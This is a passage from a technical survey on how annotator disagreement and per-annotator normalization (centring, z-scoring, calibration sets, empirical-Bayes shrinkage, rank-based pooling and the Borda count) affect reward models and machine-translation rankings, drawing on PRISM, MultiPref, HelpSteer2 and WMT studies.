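| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The examples make this plausible. One model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53 when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and a reader could reasonably prefer either answer.

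These explanations come from the researchers, since the annotators didn't give their own. The percentages cover only pairs that annotators disagreed on. Many pairs they agreed on must differ in length too, so a difference in length doesn't prove that it caused the disagreement. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other's labels, scoring 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

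After each conversation in PRISM, participants rated how much qualities such as factuality and creativity had influenced their choice, and wrote comments. In an earlier survey, they broadly agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). They also disagreed about whether a model should seem human.

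Stated reasons are also imperfect evidence. The qualities participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to state preferences in the abstract, or that those qualities may not have come up in their conversations.

Annotators can also interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Having annotators rate the same items twice won't reveal this, because each annotator can be perfectly consistent. Interviews might, as might statistical tests for questions that work differently in different groups. Clearer instructions could remove differences in interpretation, but not differences in values.

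Annotators also differ in how much is at stake for them, which is the least studied of these differences. An answer about wheelchair access may matter little to one person but determine how another person's day goes. None of the four datasets measures stakes separately from the ratings, so someone who gives extreme ratings because a lot is at stake looks the same as someone who uses the ends of the scale freely.

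### The annotator with narrow scores

Suppose an annotator, Dee, gives four responses 62, 64, 65 and 67 out of 100. Her scores may be close because she doesn't care which response the model writes, because she cares but is cautious and avoids using much of the scale, or because the responses are so alike that anyone would score them similarly.

Similar responses are a common explanation for differences in ratings. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) drew 150 response pairs from six preference datasets, and their annotators judged 26 of the pairs to be paraphrases. PRISM shows how similarity affects scores. In the first turn of a conversation, participants compared different models and mostly used a wide range of the slider. In later turns, they compared two replies from the model they had liked best, and their scores were high and fell within a narrow range. The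 same people rated both, so the spread of their scores depended partly on what they were rating.

To test this for Dee, developers could mix in responses of clearly different quality, such as a correct answer, a wrong one and an empty one. If her scores then spread out, the responses she usually rates were too similar. If she still stays between 60 and 70, she is either cautious or indifferent, and having her rate some pairs again would help tell which. A cautious annotator would keep scoring the same response higher, even if only by 3 points, while an indifferent one would reverse the order about half the time.

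Even then, a cautious annotator with strong preferences would look like a bold one with mild preferences. Dee would have to give something up to show the difference. Kirk and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they might have asked participants what they would be willing to pay.

Whether rescaling helps depends on why Dee's scores are so close together. Her standard deviation is about 2. If another annotator's is 20, dividing each person's scores by their own standard deviation enlarges the gaps between Dee's scores tenfold relative to the other annotator's. This restores her influence if she was being cautious. If she was indifferent, it amplifies noise, and if the responses were nearly identical, it turns trivial differences into large ones.

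### How much disagreement is about direction

Subtracting the same number from all of a person's scores, or dividing them all by the same positive number, never changes which of two responses that person scored higher. So when annotators disagree about which response is better, rescaling can change how much weight each side gets, but it can't remove the disagreement.

Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. *Diverging Preferences* found such disagreements in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, counting a disagreement only if at least one annotator had more than a slight preference.

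Those rates don't show that people wanted different things, because random mistakes also produce split votes. If four annotators each pick the better response with probability p, independently and without ties, the chance that they split is

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

If four annotators share a preference and each independently has a 0.9 probability of choosing the response they all prefer, they split on 34% of pairs, compared with 27% for three annotators. Because adding annotators makes a split more likely, split rates aren't directly comparable between datasets with different numbers of annotators per pair.

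When annotators strongly prefer opposite responses, accidental errors are a less likely explanation. Pairs where one annotator significantly preferred A and another significantly preferred B made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 had fewer disputes overall but more strong ones, which may be partly because the datasets recorded strength differently. MultiPref's annotators stated how strong their preference was, while HelpSteer2's researchers inferred it from rating gaps, which also depend on how widely each annotator spreads their ratings.

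In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues ranked models by which one each participant scored higher within a conversation, so a participant's habit of scoring high or low didn't affect the ranking. Compared with the overall ranking, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those in Africa. However, participants in different regions asked about different things, and rankings based on only 100 people were noisy. In the US sample, the model that people chose most often won only 45% of the time against three others picked at random.

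Ghafouri and colleagues identified four pairs of PluriHarms prompts in which one prompt should clearly be rated more harmful than the other. Annotators put the pair in the wrong order by more than 15 points in only 7.9% of ratings. They rated prompts that meant the same thing more than 30 points apart about twice as often. So on these few prompts, annotators more often shifted along the scale than reversed a clear ordering.

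These studies do not yield a single figure for the share of disagreement that is about direction. Getting one would require showing the contested pairs to the same annotators again to see whether both sides kept their positions, which would indicate a real dispute, or switched at random, which would indicate noise. None of the four datasets includes systematic repeat ratings of this kind.

### Reward models on contested pairs

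Standard reward models score two responses almost as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree. *Diverging Preferences* trained models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2's merged ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when they had strong and opposite preferences. A policy trained on such a reward learns to favor one side's answer almost as strongly as if all the annotators had preferred it.

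Training a Bradley-Terry model on every annotator's label, instead of merging the labels first, made the reward gaps smaller, but their size still didn't predict which pairs were contested. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability the model gave to its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. To test whether the gaps identified contested pairs, the team measured the chance that a method ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The model trained on merged labels scored 0.46 and the one trained on all labels scored 0.44.

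Models that predict a range of rewards for each response did somewhat better. One that predicts a mean and variance scored 0.62 on MultiPref. Another that predicts how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

Padmakumar and colleagues found a related weakness in a widely downloaded reward model. They asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would vote on each of their 150 response pairs. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. The correlation was almost the same for pairs that were paraphrases (0.63) as for the rest (0.64).

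## Centring and z-scoring each annotator's ratings

Z-scoring replaces every rating with

zᵢ(y) = (sᵢ(y) − mᵢ) / dᵢ

where sᵢ(y) is annotator i's score for response y, mᵢ is that annotator's mean score and dᵢ is the standard deviation of their scores. Centring stops after subtracting mᵢ. The subtraction and the division favor different people.

### Subtracting the mean

Suppose one annotator's ratings average 80 and a stricter annotator's average 60. After centring, an 85 becomes +5 from the first and +25 from the second. If both rated the same responses, centring doesn't change the reward gaps between those responses. If they rated different responses, the ones the stricter annotator rated gain 20 points relative to the others. This correction is fair if the annotators differ only in how they use the scale.

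Centring each annotator's ratings is a mistake if the annotators rated responses of different quality. For example, one annotator's average may be 20 points lower than another's because she mostly rated answers from a weaker model, and centring would wrongly remove that gap. Centring also discards any opinion about the whole set. If a nurse gives every medical answer a 20 because they all omit a warning, her centred ratings are all zero, as they would be if she had given every answer a 90.

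### Dividing by the standard deviation

Centring does not change the gaps between an annotator's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the gaps for annotators with a wide spread and enlarges them for annotators with a narrow spread, so weight shifts from the wide-spread annotators to the narrow-spread ones. The average squared gap between two of an annotator's ratings, drawn at random, is then 2 for every annotator. This equality holds only across all of an annotator's ratings, so annotators can still have very different influence on a single pair, as Ana, Ben and Chi did.

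Two invented annotators, one with strong opinions and one who is nearly indifferent, show how much division can amplify noise:

| | Spread of opinion | Error | Total spread | Error after z-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opinions | 20 points | 5 points | 20.6 points | 0.24 |
| Nearly indifferent | 1 point | 2 points | 2.2 points | 0.89 |

The indifferent annotator's error is less than half the other annotator's in raw points, but almost four times as large after z-scoring. Error accounts for four-fifths of the variance in the indifferent annotator's ratings, and z-scoring gives those ratings as much weight as anyone else's.

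Whether dividing by dᵢ helps to estimate a shared quality depends on where the error arises. Suppose every annotator perceives the same quality u, and annotator i's score is aᵢ + bᵢ · u plus an independent error with variance vᵢ. The most precise unbiased estimate of u weights each centred score in proportion to bᵢ/vᵢ, but z-scoring weights it in proportion to 1/dᵢ.

These weights agree if people judge equally well and differ only in how much they stretch the scale, because stretching affects their errors and opinions equally. If people use the scale alike but some are noisier, z-scoring reduces the noisier people's weight, but by too little. For example, with an opinion spread of 16 points and errors of 12 and 24 points, the best weights are 4 to 1, but z-scoring gives 1.44 to 1. If everyone's errors are the same size in points, a person who uses more of the scale is more informative, but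 z-scoring gives that person less weight.

Z-scores can't be computed for an annotator who gives every response the same score, because the standard deviation is zero. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) reports that the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly contest between translation systems, removed such annotators before computing z-scores.

Annotators whose scores barely vary stay in the data, and z-scoring can greatly magnify small differences between their scores. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, report one annotator who used only five values on a 0–100 scale. Of 100 scores, two were 83, eighteen were 84, fifty-one were 85, twenty-seven were 86 and two were 87. The standard deviation is about 0.78, so moving the slider from 85 to 86, which can be as little as six pixels on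 the screen, raises the z-score by about 1.3. An annotator with a standard deviation of 20 would have to raise a score by about 26 points to have the same effect.

Z-scoring also shifts and stretches each person's scores without changing the shape of their distribution. Another annotator in the same study put 53 of 100 scores between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34, close to marks printed on the slider. Those scores have a mean of about 79 and a standard deviation of about 24, so even a perfect 100 gets a z-score of only 0.9. The annotator who stayed near 85 gave two translations an 87, which became z-scores of almost 2.5. Even when z-scoring gives annotators equal standard deviations, some can therefore give a favorite a much higher z-score than others can.

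### Annotators have to see comparable items

An annotator's mean depends on what they rated as well as how they rate. Suppose annotator i rates response A and annotator j rates response B, and both use the scale in the same way apart from their offsets, aᵢ and aⱼ. Write ūᵢ and ūⱼ for the average quality of everything each of them rated. Leaving random error aside,

raw gap = u(A) − u(B) + (aᵢ − aⱼ)

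centred gap = u(A) − u(B) − (ūᵢ − ūⱼ)

Centring removes each annotator's offset, but it also removes real differences in average quality between their batches. It helps only if the offsets vary more than the batch averages do. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a similar problem, because an annotator who received a mixed batch will have a wider spread of ratings than one whose items were all alike.

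As Knowles points out, z-scores from annotators who rated different items make sense only if the items were comparable. If one annotator's mean is higher than another's, that annotator may be more lenient, may have rated better translations, or may even be stricter but have rated much better translations. Without shared items, the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

Knowles gives a toy example with four translations in a batch. If an annotator scores them 25, 50, 50 and 75, a 50 becomes a z-score of 0. If the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the 50 becomes 0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. The 0 could come from a deliberately damaged translation, and the 100 from a professional human translation. So a translation that the same annotator would always score 50 can get a higher or lower z-score depending on what else is in the batch.

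### What happened to the translation rankings

WMT used to have annotators rank five translations of a sentence at a time. A system lost more often if annotators happened to compare it with human translations, and less often if they compared it with weak systems. In 2017 WMT made scores from 0 to 100 its main method and z-scored them by annotator. In the standard design, each batch of 100 translations contained output from every system in about equal proportions, so a harsh annotator affected all systems alike.

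From 2019, many of the evaluations gave annotators whole documents so that they could judge each sentence in context. Each batch then had room for only some of the systems. In the 2019 English–Lithuanian evaluation, for example, one system appeared in 51 batches, and each of the other systems appeared in only 23 to 31 of those.

To test whether this mattered, Knowles reconstructed 46 rankings from 2018 to 2020, then removed some of the scores and recomputed the z-scores. Removing one system's scores can't affect another system's raw average, so any change in the order of the remaining systems comes from the z-scoring. Knowles also recorded changes in the clusters, which are groups of systems separated by statistically significant differences.

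| Scores removed | Order changed, with document context | Clusters changed, with document context | Order changed, single sentences | Clusters changed, single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations and references | 18 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 4 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Best system | 17 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Worst system | 18 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 4 of 21 | 3 of 21 |

In the 2020 English–German ranking, which Knowles picked as a dramatic case, lowering the human translations' scores reversed the order of two systems whose own ratings had not changed. Dividing the human translations' scores by 1.5 put a system called AFRL significantly ahead of one called PROMT_NMT, while dividing them by 2 put PROMT_NMT significantly ahead. The rankings were much more stable when every annotator saw nearly every system.

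Most of the changes were smaller than this, such as two close systems swapping places. Part of the data also exaggerates the problem for per-annotator normalization, because one of WMT's two annotation tools recorded batches rather than people, so each batch got its own mean and standard deviation even when the same person had completed several. But the problem still occurs with the other tool, which tracked individual workers. In the seven document-context rankings it produced in 2020, removing the human translations changed the order every time and the clusters three times.

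These tests don't show which ranking was right, or whether raw averages would have been worse. Raw averages have the opposite weakness, because they favour systems that happen to be assigned to lenient annotators. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) compared the options more directly in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors that a formula converted into scores. They sampled from these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, then measured how often a repeat study kept the order of every pair of systems that the original had found significantly different.

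Z-scoring produced more stable rankings of translation systems than using raw scores or adjusting only for each annotator's mean, but the gain was often modest when the study was well designed. Having one annotator rate every system's translation of the same document mattered more, and in the English–German data it roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations freely. Z-scoring helped most in studies that scattered the translations among annotators or gave a few people most of the work. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend it only weakly, and they add that a more stable ranking could still be less accurate.

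In reward data, the same annotators often rate both responses in a pair, as in HelpSteer2. Each annotator's tendency to rate high or low then cancels within the pair, so centring has little left to correct. Centring matters more when different people rate the responses that developers want to compare.

Crowdsourced translation studies still z-score each worker's ratings. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025), workers judged ten systems by reading or listening to their translations. With text, raw scores and z-scores produced similar rankings, which the researchers attribute to an even distribution of systems across workers. With audio, the rankings differed more, and Lan-Bridge came first on raw scores but PROMT came first on z-scores.

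### Calibration sets

Annotators can be made comparable by having all of them score one common set. Each person's mean and standard deviation then come from that set, and developers apply them to the rest of the person's ratings. Knowles proposed this in 2021, and WMT collected such calibration sets for six language pairs in 2022, with up to 100 segments in each. (A segment is usually a sentence.)

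Knowles and Lo analysed scores from annotators who had all rated the same translations in the same order, so differences in their scores couldn't come from which translations they were assigned. One English–Japanese annotator never gave a score below 52, while most of the others gave at least some scores below 25. Z-scoring is designed for this situation, provided that the lenient annotator agrees with the others about which translations are better.

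The annotators often disagreed. Knowles and Lo computed rank correlations, which are 1 when two people put the translations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Among the English–Japanese annotators, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.69, with a median of 0.25. The median was 0.48 for English–Czech and 0.14 for English–Chinese. The annotator who never scored below 52 was in the pair with the −0.10 correlation, so stretching that annotator's scores would have given more weight to an unusual set of judgments. Z-scoring can't raise any of these correlations, because it doesn't change the order in which each annotator ranked the translations.

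A calibration set is useful only if annotators keep scoring the way they did in it. Knowles and Lo compared annotators' calibration scores with their later scores and found that they mostly kept to the same range, distribution shape and favorite values. Among annotators who completed many batches, the mean of all their scores was usually close to their calibration mean. The means of single batches varied much more, so a single batch is a poor basis for normalization.

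The researchers also measured the effect of normalizing each batch with its own mean and standard deviation. If a person gives two translations the same raw score in different batches, the z-scores can differ. The rank correlation between one annotator's raw scores and z-scores usually stayed above 0.9, but this reordering lowered it to 0.76 in the worst case. With one mean and one standard deviation per person, the order would not change and the correlation would be exactly 1.

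This is good evidence that a calibration set can measure how a person uses the scale, but not that the final rankings become more accurate. The sets also lacked the deliberately damaged translations that WMT used as checks elsewhere, which most annotators scored extremely low. A calibration set can miss how someone scores a kind of item it doesn't contain.

Knowles and Lo suggest that developers could also replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores). A single extreme rating then has less effect. But the interquartile range is zero for anyone who gives the same score to the middle half of their items, so dividing by it would fail for more people than dividing by the standard deviation.

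The share of an annotator's work spent on a set of 100 segments depends on how many more they score. The English–Chinese annotators scored a median of 3,600 further segments, so the set is about 3% of a typical annotator's work. For English–Japanese the median was 800, so the share was about 11%.

For language models, having every annotator rate a common set of answers would separate an annotator's habits from the effect of which answers they happened to be assigned, but not from a low opinion of everything in the set. If the nurse from the earlier example rates a calibration set full of answers without warnings, her low mean looks like strictness. Developers aggregating preferences would still have to decide whether to subtract it.

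### From correcting scores to anchoring the scale

WMT's official ranking no longer relies on z-scores. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that annotators for most language pairs now mark the errors in a translation before scoring it from 0 to 100, and that the official score is a plain average over segments. Every annotator also completes one fixed control task, which makes it possible to model each annotator's bias and reliability.

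WMT (2026) announced contrastive evaluation, in which annotators see several translations side by side, as one of the year's largest changes for its next campaign. It named Contrastive Error Span Annotation (cESA) as the protocol for collecting these judgments. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues designed cESA to make later correction unnecessary (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). Annotators score in steps of 5%, and the form describes each range. For instance, 65% to 80% means the translation needs light proofreading, and 25% to 40% means it needs a major rewrite.

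In a small test with one translation on the screen, the new scale, guidelines and tutorial reduced the average difference between two annotators' scores from 15.9 points to 13.4. In a larger test with a different group of annotators, showing three translations at once instead of one reduced the difference from 20.0 points to 17.0 and the average time per segment from 77.8 seconds to 53.7.

Zouhar and colleagues found that annotators had a very small but consistent tendency to score a translation lower when a stronger one was on the screen. A translation's score can therefore depend on the other translations shown with it, even without z-scoring.

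Written anchors like these work because people can largely agree on how much proofreading a translation needs. They would help less with a question such as whether a chatbot's answer is too long. Even if the form defined "much too long", annotators would still apply the words to different lengths.

### Shrinkage when ratings are scarce

An annotator's mean is unreliable when they have rated only a few responses. If the first three happened to be excellent, the annotator will look generous. Shrinkage moves each annotator's estimated mean toward the average of all annotators, and moves it further for those with fewer ratings.

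Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies this old statistical idea to reward models. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It starts with a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, then describes each annotator's scores with a straight line:

sᵢ(y) = αᵢ · r(y) + β₀ᵢ + error

Here r(y) is the shared reward for response y. The slope αᵢ is how many points annotator i's score rises when the reward rises by 1, and β₀ᵢ is the annotator's offset. (Raj writes the offset as β, which would clash with the symbol for sharpness.) Because the line accounts for the reward, annotators aren't treated as generous just because they received good responses, as they would be under centring. This works only to the extent that the reward model scores better responses higher.

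PEBS first fits a separate line to each annotator. It then replaces the slope and the offset with weighted averages of the individual estimate and the estimate for the whole group:

shrunk estimate = ω · (individual estimate) + (1 − ω) · (group estimate), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

The variance τ² measures how much annotators really differ from one another. V is the sampling variance of one annotator's estimate, or how much it would vary by chance if that person rated a different handful of responses. PEBS estimates τ² by subtracting the average V from the variance of the individual estimates, since chance accounts for that part of their variation.

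In PRISM, Raj estimates a τ² of 115.7 for the offset, which means that annotators' offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Individual scores miss the group's line by about 23.5 points, so with n ratings V is roughly 23.5²/n, or 552/n. Suppose an annotator's scores average 15 points above what the group's line predicts:

| Ratings | V | ω | Offset after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 184 | 0.39 | 5.8 points |
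| 5 | 110 | 0.51 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 28 | 0.81 | 12.1 points |
| 144 (the most in PRISM) | 4 | 0.97 | 14.5 points |

The formula for ω minimizes the expected squared error, ω² · V + (1 − ω)² · τ². With five ratings, ignoring the annotator's offset (ω = 0) gives an error of about 116, and using the individual estimate in full (ω = 1) gives about 110. Setting ω to 1/2 gives about 57, because the two sources of error are uncorrelated and each one's contribution is multiplied by a quarter.

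### How well PEBS predicted ratings

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM annotators who had each given at least six ratings. The method fitted their lines on four-fifths of the ratings and predicted the rest. The measure was root-mean-square error, a kind of average miss in which large misses count extra:

| Method | Error in points | Change from one common line |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | — |
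| A separate line for each annotator | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the gain came from the offset. Adjusting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slope reduced it by 0.74%. Adjusting the offset helped even when Raj scrambled the rewards, so its gain doesn't depend on information about the responses. Knowing that an annotator usually gives high scores is enough to predict that they will do so again.

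That limits what we can conclude from the result about scale use. Annotators in PRISM rated almost no items in common, and Raj's reward model picked the preferred response in only 64% of pairs from held-out annotators. A person who asked easy questions or liked chatbots could therefore get a high offset. PEBS would predict that person's ratings better, but subtracting the offset before training would remove some of their real opinion along with their habits in using the scale.

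The gain was 7.55% when PEBS predicted each person's later ratings from earlier ones, but fell to 5.88% on the harder test of predicting the ratings in a whole conversation it hadn't seen. On the harder test, a method that matches annotators to learned types of user did better, at 8.13%, though it needs more computation for each prediction.

With about three ratings per annotator, PEBS predicted worse than the common line, and it did better only from five ratings onward. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to match the common line. In theory, the best ω never does worse than the common line on average, so the failure at three ratings probably comes from estimating a line and its uncertainty from so little data. Raj recommends using the common line until an annotator has given five ratings.

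PEBS gave almost no benefit on MultiPref, where annotators choose a point on a five-step scale between two responses. Raj derived a formula that uses a small pilot sample to predict the gain, and on four datasets of numerical scores its predictions were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain. For MultiPref it predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. The formula assumes that variation among annotators and in their errors follows bell curves, and ratings in five ordered categories don't fit that assumption. Developers with similar data would need to check the prediction on held-out ratings before relying on it.

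### Who loses from shrinkage

Shrinkage reduces the average error across annotators, but it made predictions worse for 28.1% of them. Those most at risk score in an unusual way and have given few ratings. With the PRISM figures, an annotator whose true offset is 25 points and who has given six ratings will, on average, get an estimated offset of about 14. The other 11 points remain in the data and are treated as part of the responses' quality.

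If people from a minority group gave fewer ratings, shrinkage pulls their estimates more strongly toward those of a majority they may not resemble. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority annotators whenever unusual views matter to the decision.

Shrinking annotators' slopes and offsets toward the average for their demographic group would help little in PRISM, because two people from the same group can use the scale about as differently as two people from different groups. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency predicted annotators' slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset remained after a correction for multiple tests, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation.

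### Why an annotator's own ranking stays the same

Centring, z-scoring and PEBS all apply an affine map, meaning that they multiply by one number and add another. If an annotator's multiplier α is positive, then

α · r(A) + β₀ > α · r(B) + β₀ exactly when r(A) > r(B)

Raj proves that PEBS therefore can't change how often the model picks an annotator's preferred response if every slope is positive. One of the 1,394 slopes was slightly negative, but accuracy on PRISM was still 68.34% with both the common line and PEBS. Benchmarks that count correct choices, such as RewardBench, can't measure the effect of this kind of correction.

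The effect can appear in losses that depend on the size of the gap. The Bradley-Terry loss on held-out PRISM pairs fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of annotators accounted for most of the improvement.

The argument applies to one annotator at a time. When developers combine several people's ratings, applying a separate affine map to each person's ratings can change the group's ranking. For example, z-scoring the ratings from Ana, Ben and Chi changed the winner from P to R. But centring and z-scoring have no effect if developers turn each person's own two ratings into a binary label before training.

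Raj also tested the correction in reinforcement learning with PRISM prompts. Training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy had drifted to a KL of 1.0 or more from its starting point, while training on the corrected reward remained stable. The correction may have helped partly by changing the scale of the reward, which acts like changing λ.

Raj also used the corrected reward to relabel the preference pairs, then trained new policies on them with direct preference optimization. For annotators whose data was not used in training, accuracy at picking the preferred response rose by 8.81 percentage points with Llama-3-8B, in a single training run, and by 12.90 points with Mistral-7B, averaged over seven runs. Retraining can have this effect because the policy learns from different labels, and what it learns from one person's pairs affects its responses to everyone.

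It is less clear that the correction for each annotator caused the gain. Within one annotator's pairs, a positive affine map leaves the reward model's choice unchanged, so the uncorrected reward would have produced the same labels. Some of the gain may have come from replacing inconsistent human choices with a reward model's more consistent ones. Training another policy on pairs relabeled with the uncorrected reward would show how much.

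## Keeping only the rankings

Centring and z-scoring never change which of two responses an annotator scored higher. Developers who distrust the scores can therefore skip both steps and keep only that order.

Converting ratings to rankings removes each annotator's offset and spread, along with any preference strength they stated. The resulting labels keep the direction of each preference, and some annotators still contribute a larger share of the labels than others. Tied scores have no direction, so annotators who often give ties count for less.

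### The case for rankings, and a reply

The main argument for rankings is that they stay the same under any distortion of an annotator's scale that preserves order. Centring assumes that annotators' scales differ only by a constant, and z-scoring assumes that they differ by a constant and a multiplier. Some annotators use the scale in ways that neither assumption covers, like the translation annotator who put nearly all scores close to the marks printed on the slider.

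Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, dispute the widespread belief that without assumptions about people's scales, only the ranking in their scores is useful, though they also quote John Langford, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores as program chair of a 2012 machine learning conference and "generally found it significantly harmful".

In the basic setup, two items have unknown true values, and two reviewers are randomly assigned a different item each to score. Each reviewer converts true values into scores using an unknown increasing function, which an adversary may choose. Neither reviewer scores both items, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which item is better, and is right half the time.

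No fixed rule, such as picking the higher score, beats guessing in every case. Wang and Shah prove that a partly random rule does. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(gap)) / 2

where w is an increasing function that starts at 0 and stays below 1, such as gap / (1 + gap).

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.9 and the worse item scores 0.1, so the better item is ahead by 0.8. If the strict reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.3 and the worse item scores 0.8, so the better item is behind by 0.5. The rule is right with probability 0.72 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, or 0.53 on average. The average stays above 0.5 for any pair of increasing scoring functions, because a misleading gap under one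 assignment is always smaller than the correct gap under the other.

The result refutes the claim that only the ranking is useful, but the advantage is just three percentage points. It also concerns estimating a shared quality, since it assumes that both reviewers perceive the same true value. In preference data, one annotator usually judges both responses, so rankings carry much more information than they do here. Wang and Shah had careful work such as peer review in mind, and they acknowledge that in quick crowdsourced tasks people's scores may contradict their own rankings, which are often easier and faster to give.

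### Why a pooled reward follows the Borda count

When developers fit one Bradley-Terry reward to everyone's labels, the reward ranks the responses by Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for annotators who want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key equation to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry.

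The derivation is short. Write p(A, B) for the share of labels that choose A over B. The pooled loss adds up every pair of responses, in both orders:

loss = −Σ p(A, B) · log σ(r(A) − r(B))

Each pair pushes r(A) by p(A, B) − σ(r(A) − r(B)), which is the actual win rate minus the predicted one. At the minimum the pushes cancel, so for every response A

Σ_B σ(r(A) − r(B)) = Σ_B p(A, B)

The right side is A's Borda count. If each response gets half a win against itself, the left side is the same increasing function of r(A) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher reward.

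In the example, Q wins two-thirds of its comparisons with P and two-thirds with R. The fitted rewards of 0.47 for Q, 0 for R and −0.47 for P predict win rates of 0.718 against P and 0.615 against R. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, but they average 0.667, as the equation requires.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The data are unlimited, so that p(A, B) is exact.
- Developers draw the pairs uniformly from the responses. If they draw some responses more often, comparisons with those responses count for more.
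- The model can give each response any reward it likes.
- The loss has a minimum. A small penalty on large rewards guarantees one, since a response that always won would otherwise push its reward up forever.

Real reward models break the third condition because they use one set of parameters for all responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a linear reward can then rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first, which an unconstrained reward could not do. Developers also change the rule if they take a majority vote on each pair before training. The model then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise majorities a response wins, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

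Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile among each annotator's own scores. So keeping only the rankings also normalizes each annotator's scores, and does so more drastically than z-scoring. Ana's scores of 95, 50 and 5 and Ben's scores of 70, 68 and 60 both become top, middle and bottom. The 2-point gap between Ben's top two responses then counts as much as the 45-point gap between Ana's.

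### Minorities with strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The high-income majority finds the mention slightly annoying, while the low-income minority may need the grant to afford college. If 80% of labels come from high-income students, the reward for mentioning the grant ends up 1.39 below the reward for leaving it out, and the gap would be the same if the low-income students cared a hundred times as much.

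The majority isn't always the winner, however. In another of their examples, X is the best response on average and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%:

| | Value to annotators | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Y | 3 for 90%, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.25 |

Y gets the highest reward because it beats Z more reliably than X does. Halpern and colleagues say this favors wide acceptance over strong support, and they cite the old criticism that Borda count helps bland options beat distinctive ones. Some people would want that in a chatbot that serves everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

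They also tested the theorem on simulated comparisons. The options were numbers from 0 to 1, and everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upward, half the people valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The average value therefore keeps rising up to 1, but the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count, under which the option at 1 only ties with the option at 0.45.

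Siththaranjan and colleagues tested language-model rewards using two instructions in place of two groups of people. They took Anthropic's data, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness, and had GPT-3.5 relabel half of it so that the prompt no longer revealed which instruction applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs, each containing a safe response and a "jailbroken" one, in which a trick prompt had drawn out harmful content. A model trained only on harmlessness preferred the jailbroken response in 3.7% of pairs, one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. Pooling can therefore dilute a safety preference, though many rules for combining the labels would have had a similar effect.

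Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that rankings recover the order of average values when annotators' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with the exception of some unusual distributions. That assumption is reasonable for random error around a shared quality, but it doesn't hold when some responses divide people more than others, as X does.

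### What noisy choices reveal about intensity

So far the annotators in the example have always chosen the response they scored higher. Real people waver, and they waver more when they care less. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi choose with probability

P(A over B) = σ((score of A − score of B) / 20)

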